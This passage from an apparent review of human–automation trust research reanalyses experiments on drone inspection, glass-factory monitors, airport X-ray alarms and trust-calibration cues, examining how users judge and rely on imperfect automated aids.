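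Strickland and colleagues fitted several models of learning to each student's estimates. A delta rule with two speeds fit best overall in seven of the eight groups. In this model, a person keeps one estimate that updates slowly and another that updates quickly. They report the slow one, but switch to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that conditions have changed.

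In the group that started with 60% reliability, the average slow rate was 0.03, the fast rate 0.38 and the threshold 35 percentage points. Suppose a drone user with these values starts at 90% and sees two errors in a row. After the first error, the slow estimate is 87% and the fast one 56%. The difference of 31 points is below the threshold, so the user says 87%. After the second, the estimates are 85% and 35%. The difference is now above the threshold, so the user says 35%. If the drone gets the next checkpoint right, the fast estimate rises to 59%, the difference falls below the threshold, and the user says 85% again.

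Such a user may overreact to a short run of errors and still be slow to recognize a real change. When a storm cuts reliability from 90% to 50%, the slow estimate takes about 16 results on average to fall below 75%. The drift alarm described earlier goes off after about nine.

People also differ a great deal. One model clearly fitted best for 83% of the students. Among those whose automation's reliability dropped only from 90% to 70%, a model with no learning fitted 47% best. Some of these students may not have been trying. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) reports that such differences are partly predictable, since a decision tree based on personal characteristics identified a person's type of trust dynamics with 70% accuracy.

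The order of errors may also matter. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a pilot study in which clinicians, mostly nurses, rated AI recommendations on 21 cases and received feedback. Trust declined over one series of cases and stayed fairly stable over another. The paper attributes this partly to where the errors occurred in the series and how convincing the recommendations looked.

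### How large a drop people notice

In these experiments, reliability often changed by 20 points or more. Smaller drops are harder to distinguish from chance variation. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analyzed a scratch inspection task in which 60 people checked an automated system's verdicts on smartphone screens. In each of 12 scenarios, participants first learned the system's normal reliability, either 75% or 90%, over at least 60 trials. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Participants pressed a "Failure" button if they thought the system had become less reliable.

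The table shows how large a drop it took, according to the fitted model, for the chance of a report to reach 50%.

| Trials since the drop | System initially 75% reliable | System initially 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| 60 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 80 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

The values for 20 trials are extrapolations because no drop exceeded 10 points. Under the model, a typical participant has only about a 14% chance of reporting a 10-point drop within 20 trials, but a more than 90% chance within 100.

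By 100 trials, people needed a larger drop in reliability to report a failure in the system that started at 90% than in the one that started at 75%. Tan and colleagues suggest that high early reliability makes people dismiss the first errors as chance. But the lower threshold for the 75% system partly reflects false reports. According to the model, a typical participant had a 31% chance of reporting a failure within 100 trials when the 75% system had not changed, compared with 9% for the 90% system. Participants were better at distinguishing a 10-point drop from no drop when the system started at 90%. This makes statistical sense, because a fall from 90% to 80% doubles the errors, while a fall from 75% to 65% increases them by only two fifths.

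Participants varied widely in how readily they pressed the button. With the unchanged 90% system, a participant one standard deviation more cautious than average had about a 1% chance of making a false report within 100 trials, while one who was one standard deviation less cautious had a 39% chance. If a supervisor relied on inspectors to report a decline, the reports would therefore depend as much on the inspectors' caution as on the system's reliability. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual reality study, also found that people's observation of changes in a robot's reliability differed from what the outcome probabilities would predict.

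### Feedback about the system or about the user

Feedback can cover the system's decisions, the user's, or both. In *Feedback on system or operator performance*, Sarter and Lu (2019) had people do a target identification task with automated help, giving ten of them feedback on the automation's performance and another ten feedback on their own. The size and duration of the changes in reliability varied across four scenarios. Feedback on the automation helped people adjust their estimates of its reliability sooner, especially when the changes were large and long-lasting. It had no detectable effect on their trust ratings or performance, though with ten people in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

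Users need longer to detect a change in the aid's reliability from feedback on their own performance than from feedback on the aid's. The user in the earlier example is right 75% of the time alone and follows the aid in half of all disagreements. If the aid's reliability falls from 90% to 50%, the user's final accuracy falls from 82.5% to 62.5%. This drop is half as large as the aid's, so detecting it takes roughly four times as many results. The user also can't tell from this feedback whether the aid or their own judgment has declined.

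Users still need feedback on their own performance to correct misplaced self-confidence. This feedback should score the user's unaided answer, since the drone may have made the final answer accurate. The ship task did this by having users answer before they saw the recommendation. In a task with Auto and Manual buttons, the designer could occasionally ask users who rely on Auto to inspect a checkpoint by eye.

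### After every decision or in summary

Feedback after every decision reaches the user soonest, but it also draws attention to the latest result. The two-speed model suggests that a couple of errors can then strongly sway the user's estimate of reliability. A summary such as "right at 17 of the last 20 checkpoints" counts the results for the user and shows single errors alongside the correct decisions. Tan and colleagues recommend summarizing past performance and displaying trends early, but did not test either. None of the experiments above compared a summary with feedback after every decision, so the choice between them rests on arithmetic and on what those experiments show about learning.

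Small declines are easier to detect in long summaries. Suppose the drone's reliability falls from 90% to 80%, and the user suspects a problem when a summary of 20 results contains at least four errors. The user will catch the decline in 59% of summaries, but will also suspect a problem in 13% of summaries when reliability hasn't changed. If each summary instead covers 100 results and the user reacts to at least 15 errors, the user will catch the decline in 92% of summaries and raise a false alarm in 7%.

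Without a summary, Tan and colleagues' participants eventually did about as well as that. In the model, a typical participant using the system that started at 90% has a 94% chance of reporting a 10-point drop within 100 trials and a 9% chance of a false report. But these people checked every verdict and had been told to watch for a decline. Summaries should help more when users check only some items or have other work to do.

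A summary of 100 results changes too slowly to show the effect of a storm that lasts eight checkpoints. Shortening it to eight results doesn't solve the problem, because a drone that is right half the time will get at least six of eight right by chance 14% of the time.

Grouping results by conditions avoids the choice between a summary that reacts too slowly and one that is too noisy. After several storms, the drone could report "right at 21 of the last 40 storm checkpoints" beside "right at 36 of the last 40 in fine weather". When the next storm begins, the user can check the drone's storm record instead of learning from new errors. The same format works when correct answers arrive days late. In conditions with no recorded results, the user still needs to see results one at a time, with a count of how many the current figure is based on.

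## What users do with automated quality control and baggage screening

In quality control and baggage screening experiments, each item is either faulty or sound and the experimenter knows which, so these tasks are a good test of whether people learn how far to rely on a system when they see its results. The best-known experiments are set in an imaginary glass factory. The researchers conclude that users judge a system's accuracy correctly and adjust their trust to match. The trust ratings partly support this conclusion, but the participants' choices are harder to reconcile with it.

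### Monitors in a glass factory

Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017), in *User Trust Dynamics*, had 21 people check drinking glasses on a simulated production line. Before seeing each glass, participants clicked "Pass" or "Examine" with only a warning light to guide them. The light turned red if an automatic quality monitor judged the glass faulty. The screen then showed the glass, and their score rose or fell by a fictitious $100. After each glass, they rated their trust in the monitor from 1 to 7.

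Everyone judged 30 glasses with each of four monitors, which were 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% reliable. The perfect monitor came first and the others followed in random order. Yu and colleagues rescaled the ratings so that each person's lowest rating became 0 and their highest became 1.

Trust in the three imperfect monitors began at around 0.6. It settled after 20 to 25 glasses for the 90% and 80% monitors, and after 26 for the 70% monitor. Trust in the 80% monitor held up, but trust in the 70% monitor declined to about 0.33.

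One error lowered trust by 0.17 on average, two in a row by 0.32, and three in a row by 0.58. Gains from correct results leveled off near 0.20, and five in a row raised trust no more than four did. Yu and colleagues conclude that each further error lowers trust more than the one before. Their averages show this only for the third error, which lowered trust by a further 0.26. The second lowered it by 0.15, slightly less than the first. Runs of three errors were also rare, with only about 15 to 20 expected by chance across all participants, mostly with the 70% monitor.

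*Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?* (Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, 2019) tested less reliable monitors as well. Thirty people worked with seven monitors, from 90% to 30% reliable, for 30 glasses each. After every glass, they also estimated how often the monitor had been right so far. Trust did not differ significantly between monitors after one glass, but by the fifth, average trust was higher the more reliable the monitor was. By the end, participants' estimates were close for the 90%, 80% and 70% monitors and more than 10 percentage points off for the 50%, 40% and 30% ones.

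The monitors were easier to judge than a real system would be because their errors were spread evenly. The 80% monitor made exactly two errors in each set of ten glasses, so anyone who counted errors over the first ten knew its reliability. If it had instead had an independent 20% chance of error on each glass, it would have made no errors in the first ten 11% of the time and four or more 12% of the time.

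In both experiments, trust also reportedly declined when reliability was below a threshold, which was between 70% and 80% in the first experiment and about 70% in the second. Yu and colleagues advise designers to be cautious about a system that errs more than 20% of the time. But the 70% monitor was the worst of four in the first experiment and the third best of seven in the second, so participants may have been judging the monitors against each other. A 70% reliable system can also be worth having if its users would get only 60% right without it.

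### Whether participants adjusted correctly

The most striking evidence that participants adjusted their trust correctly is a correlation of 0.9996 between the monitors' reliability and participants' trust over the last five glasses. However, it is based on only four pairs of averages, one for each monitor. These averages lie almost exactly on a straight line, but that doesn't show that trust was at the right level. Reliability falls by 30 percentage points from the perfect monitor to the 70% one, while trust falls by about two thirds of its range. Because trust ratings were rescaled using each person's own highest and lowest ratings, the results can't show whether anyone trusted a monitor too much or too little.

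The averages also hide large differences between people. *Do I Trust a Machine?* (Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, 2018) appears to analyze the same data, since its main test result is identical. It sorts participants into two groups by their final trust ratings. Among the 13 people in the first group, average trust in the imperfect monitors ended between 0.08 and 0.73, with more reliable monitors trusted more. Among the eight in the second, it ended between 0.70 and 0.94, and the order did not match the monitors' reliability. Sorting people by their ratings guarantees some difference between the groups, but it doesn't explain why the second group had the order wrong after 30 glasses with immediate feedback.

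Participants also never had to recalibrate their trust in a familiar system, as a drone user must when a storm begins. They knew that each block of glasses came with a different monitor to learn about, and its reliability stayed the same throughout the block. Yu and colleagues leave changing reliability to later work.

The participants' choices are a bigger problem for the conclusion. The light was their only evidence of whether a glass was faulty. If good and faulty glasses are equally common, and the monitor errs equally often on both, the best strategy is to follow it every time, as with Short's snow forecasts. With a 70% reliable monitor, always following it gives 70% correct decisions, while following it on a random 70% of glasses gives 58%. Psychologists use the term "probability matching" for choosing an option about as often as it turns out to be right.

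In the first experiment, this only slightly reduced participants' share of correct decisions. *Trust and Reliance Based on System Accuracy* (Yu, Taib and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper that appears to report the same data, found that average reliance stayed above 90% for all four monitors and fell significantly only for the one that was 70% accurate. Following that monitor 90% of the time gives 66% correct decisions, 4 percentage points below the best possible. In 2018, Yu and colleagues acknowledged that the lower reliance was "not optimal" and suggested that some participants may have thought the monitor was worse than chance.

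The 2019 results show that such misjudgments can't be the whole explanation. Over the last five glasses, participants who thought a monitor was right 71% to 80% of the time followed it only 79% of the time. If the monitor was right 75% of the time, overriding it at random on the other 21% would make about 65% of their decisions correct, compared with 75% if they always followed it. Participants who thought a monitor was right at most 10% of the time still followed it 45% of the time, although by their own estimate they would have been right at least 90% of the time by doing the opposite. In 2017, Yu and colleagues had expected people to consistently reverse the advice of such a poor monitor.

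Relying less on the 70% monitor was therefore not an improvement, because participants had no better source of information, such as a look at the glass. A designer who sees reliance rise and fall with reliability should first ask what users could have done instead of following the system.

Yu and colleagues also propose inferring users' trust from how often they follow the system. Over the 30 glasses, the correlation between average trust and average reliance was 0.98 for the 70% monitor but only 0.06 for the 90% monitor. Changes in trust are hard to infer from people's choices when they follow a system almost every time.

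### Explosives alarms at the airport

Airport screeners have their own evidence because they can see the X-ray image. Detection software draws a red frame around anything in a cabin bag that might be explosive, and the screener decides whether to clear the bag or send it for a search. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports a test of 122 screeners with three simulated versions of such software. The table gives the results from CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research center for security screening. Compliance is the share of flagged bags that screeners judged to contain a prohibited item.

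| Version of the software | Explosives flagged | False alarm rate | Alarms that were true | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to current machines | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Active for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners complied with a share of alarms close to the share that were true, similar to the matching in the glass factory. That need not be a mistake here, because a screener who could identify every true alarm from the image would also comply with 30% of alarms when 30% are true. Screeners complied more often with true alarms than with false ones. But with the first version, they ignored about half the true alarms on bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator and often look like harmless organic material. Hügli and colleagues call this a strong cry-wolf effect, in which people learn to ignore true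 alarms after frequent false ones.

The software flags 86% of bare explosives. If screeners act on half of those alarms, they catch 43% of bare explosives by using the software. They would catch more with software that flags only 60% if they acted on every alarm.

Ignoring alarms is also hard to justify because a missed explosive is much worse than a needless search. If 30% of alarms are true and the screener can't tell which, searching every flagged bag is the better choice whenever a miss is more than 2.3 times as bad as a needless search. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds very low for this reason, even though the resulting false alarms can reduce users' trust and make them respond less.

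The problem may be worse at real checkpoints. The figures in the table imply that about 9% of the images contained explosives. At airports, only 1% to 2% do, even counting the simulated explosives that authorities use to test screeners. If 1% of images contained explosives, only about 4% of the first version's alarms would be true.

When fewer than half of alarms are true, Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond. CASRA specifies that screeners should send every flagged bag for a search, which it considers feasible without extra staff if the software flags about 5% of bags, but impractical at 20%. Under this rule, screeners' trust no longer affects how they respond to an alarm, so the rule's effectiveness depends on the software's accuracy.

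*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a later experiment in which 100 screeners looked for prohibited items hidden in electronic devices. The software flagged 75% of explosives and had a false alarm rate of 9%. When the devices were inside packed bags, screeners ignored many alarms and missed many bombs. They also missed most of the explosives the software had not flagged, which the paper attributes to over-reliance.

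Screeners followed the software too little when it raised an alarm and too much when it didn't, which fits how often each message was right. Explosives were in 4.2% of images, so about 27% of alarms were true, while about 99% of unflagged images contained no explosives. A single trust score for the software can't capture this difference.

### An alarm in the wrong place

The kind of error can matter even when overall reliability stays the same. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the results of 99 screeners who looked for bombs, guns and knives with software that detected only explosives. The screeners were in three groups, and in each group the software made 48 true alarms and 32 false ones and was right on 91% of images. In one group, the false alarms were all on harmless bags. In another, they were all miscues,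 where the bag contained a gun or knife but the software's red frame was somewhere else. The third group had an equal mix of the two.

Screeners in both groups with miscues missed knives about 8 percentage points more often, even though they recognized many of the miscues as false alarms. Huegli and colleagues suggest that miscues may lead people to stop searching the image too soon.

Average trust did not differ significantly between the three groups, ranging from 2.9 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale. Neither a trust questionnaire nor a display of overall reliability would have revealed the problem, since the software was 91% reliable in every group. To find it, designers need to record whether an alarm pointed to the right place, as well as whether it was justified.

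### What expertise changes

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students in a search for guns and knives. Half of each group could use an automated aid that was right 75% of the time. The aid never cleared a bag containing a weapon, though it sometimes drew a frame around the wrong object. Sensitivity (d′) was 1.49 for students with the aid and 1.15 for students without it. For screeners, the aid made almost no difference (2.33 with it and 2.29 without).

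Although the aid did not help them, screeners agreed with it more often than students did. Screeners complied with 76% of its alarms and accepted 96% of its "no target" messages, while students complied with 58% and accepted 88%. Chavaillaz and colleagues point out that 76% is close to the aid's 75% reliability, and suggest that experts are better at estimating how reliable an aid is. But a screener who finds a gun without help also counts as complying with the alarm, so skill alone could produce much of this agreement.

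Students and screeners gave similar trust ratings. Students who trusted the aid more also complied with more of its alarms (a correlation of 0.56), but the correlation was near zero (−0.06) among the 12 screeners in this analysis. The comparison is weak with so few people, but it suggests that experts' trust ratings may not predict their behavior well.

### Graded alarms

One way to make alarms more informative is to show how certain the system is. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested such graded alarms, also called likelihood alarms, in a simulated subway checkpoint. Students searched X-ray images for items such as knives and guns, which were in 30% of the images. They knew that the system was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, depending on their group. Each student saw 100 images with each of three alarm types:

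- A binary alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe".
- A graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for images on which the system was less certain.
- An automated decision hid the images that the system judged safe, so students checked only the rest.

Zhou compared sensitivity only for the first two, because hiding images changes the task. The table gives approximate d′ values for the binary alarm. The last column shows the theoretical maximum for a person and a system together. This is calculated with the square-root formula used earlier, which *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) also gives as an upper limit, and assumes an unaided d′ of 2, Zhou's rough estimate for most participants.

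| System's reliability | System alone | Student with binary alarm | Theoretical maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 1.68 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 2.56 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Zhou describes the result at 70% reliability as a 70% improvement on the system alone. But if students could reach 2 without help, the alarm made them slightly worse. The experiment had no unaided condition that could settle this.

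With the graded alarm, students in the 90% group had a d′ of 1.87, well below their result with the binary alarm and below that of the system alone. In the other groups, results did not differ significantly between the two alarms. Zhou concludes that graded alarms suit less reliable systems, and that with a highly reliable system the extra messages add little information and cause confusion.

The alarm's design doesn't fit that explanation well. The next table shows how many of every 100 images received each message, with the number that contained a forbidden item in parentheses.

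| Message | 70% reliable system | 90% reliable system |
|---|---|---|
| "Danger" | 13 (9) | 27 (24) |
| "Warning" | 29 (12) | 7 (3) |
| "Possible safe" | 35 (7) | 9 (2) |
| "Safe" | 23 (2) | 57 (1) |

If "Warning" counts as "item present" and "Possible safe" as "item absent", the 90% reliable system makes 10 errors per 100 images, six of them among the 16 images with uncertain messages. The 70% reliable system makes 30 errors, 24 of them among 64 uncertain images. The graded alarm therefore narrows down the likely errors much better when the system is more reliable. With the 90% reliable system, students could have accepted "Danger" and "Safe" and spent their effort on the other 16 images. If the drop in performance is real, it probably comes more from how they used the messages than from a lack of information.

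This result may also be due to chance, because each reliability group had only six people. Zhou recruited 21 students and analyzed 18, but explains only one of the three exclusions. That student was less accurate than the system, and dropping people for this reason makes the system seem more helpful than it was. The trust ratings are also weak evidence. Students in the 90% group rated the automated decision highest and those in the 70% group trusted it least, but only one of 15 comparisons between alarm types was significant. This is too little evidence to justify abandoning graded alarms in reliable systems.

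### Inspectors who can see the product

Marking the location of a suspected fault gives inspectors something to check. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), workers from an electronics factory made 9,600 judgments of whether products were defective, with help from an AI. Adding heat maps to explain the AI's verdicts cut the median error rate to a fifth of what it was with the verdicts alone. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that workers without heat maps were more than three times as likely to override correct advice. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from reducing under-reliance.

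Heat maps can also point to the wrong place, as the red frames did at the airport. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) simulated a chocolate factory in which participants looked for faulty bars and always saw the AI's verdict. In half of the experiment, they also saw highlights on the image, which the researchers had placed by hand, sometimes deliberately in the wrong position. Highlights made participants faster, but their effect on errors depended heavily on how accurate the AI and the highlights were.

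*Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection* (Aharari, 2026) proposes showing inspectors less evidence when the model is more confident. They would see only the verdict above 90% confidence, subtle overlays between 60% and 90%, and the full evidence below 60%. For conveyor belts, however, the design uses prominent alerts only for high-confidence defects and softer cues for borderline items. This should reduce alarm fatigue, but it draws less attention to the items where a human check may be most useful. Aharari has not yet tested the design with users.

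Designers should also track where inspectors look, as a system on a working assembly line shows. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes an inspection station for kitchen hoods at the Silverline factory. The station cut the time for a quality check from 82 to 61 seconds, and operators looked at the part 82% less often, which the paper presents as a lighter visual workload. But the defect detector was only about 85% accurate, and operators who look less may miss its errors unless they know when to look. Most of the errors were false alarms on white hoods, so the station could prompt operators to check the part whenever it reports a defect on a white hood.

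## Detecting misplaced reliance and cueing the user

An inspector who has stopped checking the system's work needs a prompt when checking would help. Okamura and Yamada decide when to give that prompt by observing the user's choices instead of asking about trust. Gaze, heart rate or brain activity might also reveal trust without asking the user, but measuring them usually requires special equipment.

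As before, R is the system's reliability and H the user's capability. Let T be the user's trust and S their self-confidence. Okamura and Yamada define two conditions:

Over-trust: T > S and H > R

Under-trust: T < S and H < R

A user over-trusts the system when they use it even though they would do better themselves, and under-trusts it when they work by hand even though the system would do better.

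The designer can infer the first half of each condition from the user's choice, without measuring trust (T) or self-confidence (S). If the "confidence vs. trust" hypothesis is right, pressing Auto shows that T exceeds S, and pressing Manual shows the reverse. The second half compares the actual performance of the user and the system, which the designer has to estimate.

### Wrong beliefs and wrong choices

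These conditions differ from the simple definition of over-trust as trust that exceeds reliability. Suppose trust is 0.7, reliability 0.6 and user capability 0.5. The user overestimates the system by 10 percentage points but is still right to choose it, so no cue is needed. The table compares the two definitions in this case and three others.

| Trust (T) | Self-confidence (S) | Reliability (R) | Capability (H) | Choice | Plain definition | Behavioral conditions |
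|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Auto | Over-trust | Neither |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Auto | Over-trust | Over-trust |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Auto | Calibrated | Over-trust |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 | Manual | Calibrated | Under-trust |

The last two cases are the earlier examples of users who misjudge only themselves. The method still labels them as over-trusting or under-trusting. A cue would point them to the better button, but the label would mislead a designer deciding what to teach them.

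In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) drop self-confidence and compare trust directly with capability. Over-trust then requires T > H > R, so anyone who meets the condition overestimates the system. But a button press can show only how trust compares with the skill users think they have, so the version with self-confidence more accurately describes what the method detects.

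By contrast, *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for calibrating trust while a system is running, uses the plain definition. It subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust and displays a warning when the gap exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 5 points, it would warn the user in the first case. That user might then switch to Manual and get 50% right instead of 60%, but would already have been warned if reliability later fell to 0.45. This approach also needs a running estimate of trust, which Okamura and Yamada avoid.

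### From single choices to a cue

One wrong choice may be a slip, so the algorithm waits for a second. At each checkpoint it takes three steps:

1. Estimate the system's reliability and the user's capability under present conditions.
2. Flag the choice as over-trust if the user pressed Auto and capability is higher, or as under-trust if the user pressed Manual and reliability is higher.
3. Show a cue if the current choice has a flag and at least one of the previous two choices has the same flag.

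The next table shows an invented user at ten checkpoints. The user's capability is 75% throughout, and the drone's reliability is 90% in fine weather and 50% in a storm.

| Checkpoint | Weather | Choice | Flag | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine | Auto | – | – |
| 2 | Fine | Manual | Under-trust | – |
| 3 | Fine | Auto | – | – |
| 4 | Storm | Auto | Over-trust | – |
| 5 | Storm | Auto | Over-trust | **Cue** |
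| 6 | Storm | Manual | – | – |
| 7 | Storm | Auto | Over-trust | **Cue** |
| 8 | Storm | Manual | – | – |
| 9 | Fine | Manual | Under-trust | – |
| 10 | Fine | Manual | Under-trust | **Cue** |

The slip at checkpoint 2 has no consequences. At checkpoint 7, the user gets a cue even though their previous choice was correct, because the flag from checkpoint 5 still counts. A user who chose wrongly at every third checkpoint would never get a cue.

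The rule mostly cues people who habitually press Auto during storms. Once a storm has lasted three checkpoints, the chance of a cue at any given checkpoint is about 4% for someone who presses Auto at random in 15% of storm checkpoints, and 77% for someone who presses it in 80% of them.

*Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) argues that the method cannot prevent over-trust because it detects it only after a sequence of wrong choices. In a storm of eight checkpoints, a user can expect four correct results by always pressing Auto, six by always pressing Manual, and 5.5 by pressing Auto twice, seeing a cue and then switching to Manual. The cue can therefore recover at most three quarters of what the user would gain by pressing Manual throughout, and less in a shorter storm.

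The real delay may have been longer. In the first drone experiment, the storm began after the sixth checkpoint, so these rules could produce a cue at the eighth. Okamura and Yamada write that no cues appeared at checkpoints 7 to 9, but a table in the same paper gives cue rates for checkpoint 9. The software may have waited until the storm had lasted three checkpoints.

Okamura adapted the detector for a task in which people steered a drone continuously. The software recorded whether the autopilot was on every 0.12 seconds, averaged these readings over 12 seconds, and counted the user as relying on the autopilot if the average exceeded a threshold. If that threshold is one half, a user who takes the controls after a long period on autopilot still counts as relying on it for about six seconds, and may get a cue about a choice they have already reversed.

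### Four cues and a hidden supervisor

Okamura and Yamada designed four cues for the first experiment:

- a red warning sign in the shape of an upside-down triangle
- a tone that falls from 400 to 250 Hz
- a balloon with the words "This choice might not be a good idea."
- an animated drone with an unhappy cartoon face

The cue came immediately after the user pressed the button. The tone played once, while the other three cues appeared near the Auto button for two seconds. Okamura and Yamada describe no way to undo the choice, so it seems a cue could affect only choices at later checkpoints.

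The cues contain no information about the drone's condition. Okamura left it out deliberately, reasoning that a user with misplaced trust is probably already having trouble understanding the system's information. The cue is meant to use a separate channel to make the user look again at what has changed. The idea comes from research by Komatsu and colleagues on "artificial subtle expressions", simple signals that accompany a machine's main message without interfering with it.

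In Okamura's scheme, a component called trust calibration AI, separate from the AI that inspects the road, issues the cues. This component observes the user's choices, estimates reliability and capability, determines which button is better, and shows a cue when the user's choices conflict with that result. The user still makes every decision because, under this scheme, the user is responsible for the outcome.

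This arrangement suits only tasks that both the user and the system can do, where the choice between them recurs and performance matters most. Okamura's examples include security inspection, cooperative medical diagnosis and cars that drive themselves only under certain conditions. He excludes fully self-driving cars because their passengers can't take over.

Okamura also argues that users' trust in the supervisor is not an issue, because they don't know it exists. This is doubtful, because users see its cues and can learn to ignore them if they are often wrong, as baggage screeners did with false alarms. A supervisor that can identify the better option could also assign the task itself. The case for a cue is therefore strongest when the user may have information the supervisor lacks, or when the law requires or the employer wants a person to decide.

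### Knowing what the user can do

The supervisor needs to know the user's capability, but Okamura and Yamada do not offer a general way to estimate it. They suggest estimating it from features of the task and the surroundings, or measuring it in trial runs. For their second experiment, they had 32 other people inspect every checkpoint by hand. These people got 83% right in fine weather and 79% in the storm, while the drone got 88% and 50%.

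On average, the participants and the drone ranked as the method assumed, but the method applied that ranking to every participant. In the storm, the gap was 29 percentage points, so the ranking could hold despite large individual differences. In fine weather, the gap was only 5 points, so some participants were probably better than the drone, and a cue to stop inspecting by hand was bad advice for them.

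Testing each user takes many trials when the user and the system are close in accuracy. If a user gets 83% of inspections right, a designer needs about 220 trial inspections to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Twenty would usually be enough to show that a user who gets 79% right is better than a coin toss. A designer could therefore limit cues to conditions in which either the user or the system is clearly better.

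### Whether people still outdo machines on poor images

Before measuring anyone's performance, Okamura and Yamada assumed that the storm would impair the drone's recognition more than the user's. They cited studies, including one from 2018 by Geirhos and colleagues, in which people recognized objects in blurred or noisy images better than the best neural networks did. More recent comparisons do not support this as a general rule.

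In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 19 people and a range of vision models on six artificial distortions, such as breaking images into mosaics or covering them with stickers. The best models matched or outperformed the best human observers overall. These models were far ahead when stickers or shapes covered parts of the image or its brightness varied in a checkerboard pattern, but people beat every model on the most severe version of a distortion that cut images into vertical lines. Participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, whereas a manual drone inspection took roughly 15 seconds.

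People may still have an advantage over models on blurred images. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared models with existing data on human object recognition and found that models were typically more accurate on clear images, while people often did better under strong blur. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), small models' accuracy on questions about whether an object was present fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur, and many of their answers stayed the same as the picture became unreadable.

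Performance can drop much less in ordinary bad weather than it did in the drone experiments or in the thick fog that Fauzan and Surya studied. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models on questions about driving and everyday videos. Artificial weather and camera faults lowered the models' average accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points. Model rankings also changed between artificial and real weather. One model beat another in all four simulated bad driving conditions but lost to it in all four real ones, so designers can't rely on simulations alone to rank systems.

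Crack detection on bridges is closer to the pothole task. In *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026) found that their detector outperformed two published estimates of human inspectors' performance on cracks shorter than 150 mm, but only one of them on longer cracks. The test used 239 photographs in which inspectors had already marked the length of the crack, so it left out cracks that inspectors had missed. The marks may also have helped the detector. The comparison covers only how many cracks the detector and the inspectors find, not false alarms. Kompanets and colleagues cite an earlier case study of concrete bridges in which an algorithm with about 90% accuracy mistook most surface irregularities for cracks.

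The assumption held in the drone experiments because Okamura and Yamada set the drone's reliability in storms to 50%. In other settings, a designer needs to test the actual system and its users on the same images, in each kind of weather.

### Wrong estimates and hurried users

These tests also go out of date when the system is updated. He and colleagues raised one model's accuracy on real bad-weather videos from 76.7% to 81.1% by training it on artificial bad weather. An update of that size would move a system's accuracy from just below a user's 79% capability to just above it.

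If nobody adjusts the supervisor after such an update, its cues in bad weather will be backward. It will cue users who notice the improvement and press Auto, but not those who stay on Manual. Cues appear only when a user's choices conflict with the supervisor's answer, so a supervisor that ranks Auto and Manual in the wrong order will cue only users who choose correctly. A wrong display, by comparison, shows every user the same figure and leaves them to weigh it.

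Warning users that an AI's confidence estimates may be off only partly solves the problem. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), most participants who had help judging an AI's confidence scores could tell when it was overconfident or underconfident, but they then also trusted its predictions less and relied on it too little.

The supervisor can also misclassify haste as over-trust, because Auto was the faster button. Okamura and Yamada argue that speed can't have been decisive, since participants chose Manual more often after cues despite the extra time. That may be true of those who switched, but those who kept pressing Auto may still have been in a hurry. The weight on user capability, γ, could account for haste, but only if someone measured it for the task. Time was less of a constraint in the second experiment, where participants had 20 minutes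 and took about nine on average.

Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, also object that the method counts wrong choices but ignores what the user has seen, such as which tasks the system failed on and when earlier cues appeared. Two users with the same flags may therefore need different help. One may have just watched the drone miss an obvious pothole and be about to switch anyway, while the other has seen nothing wrong. Their alternative method predicts the user's next choice.

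### Calibrating trust or telling users to switch

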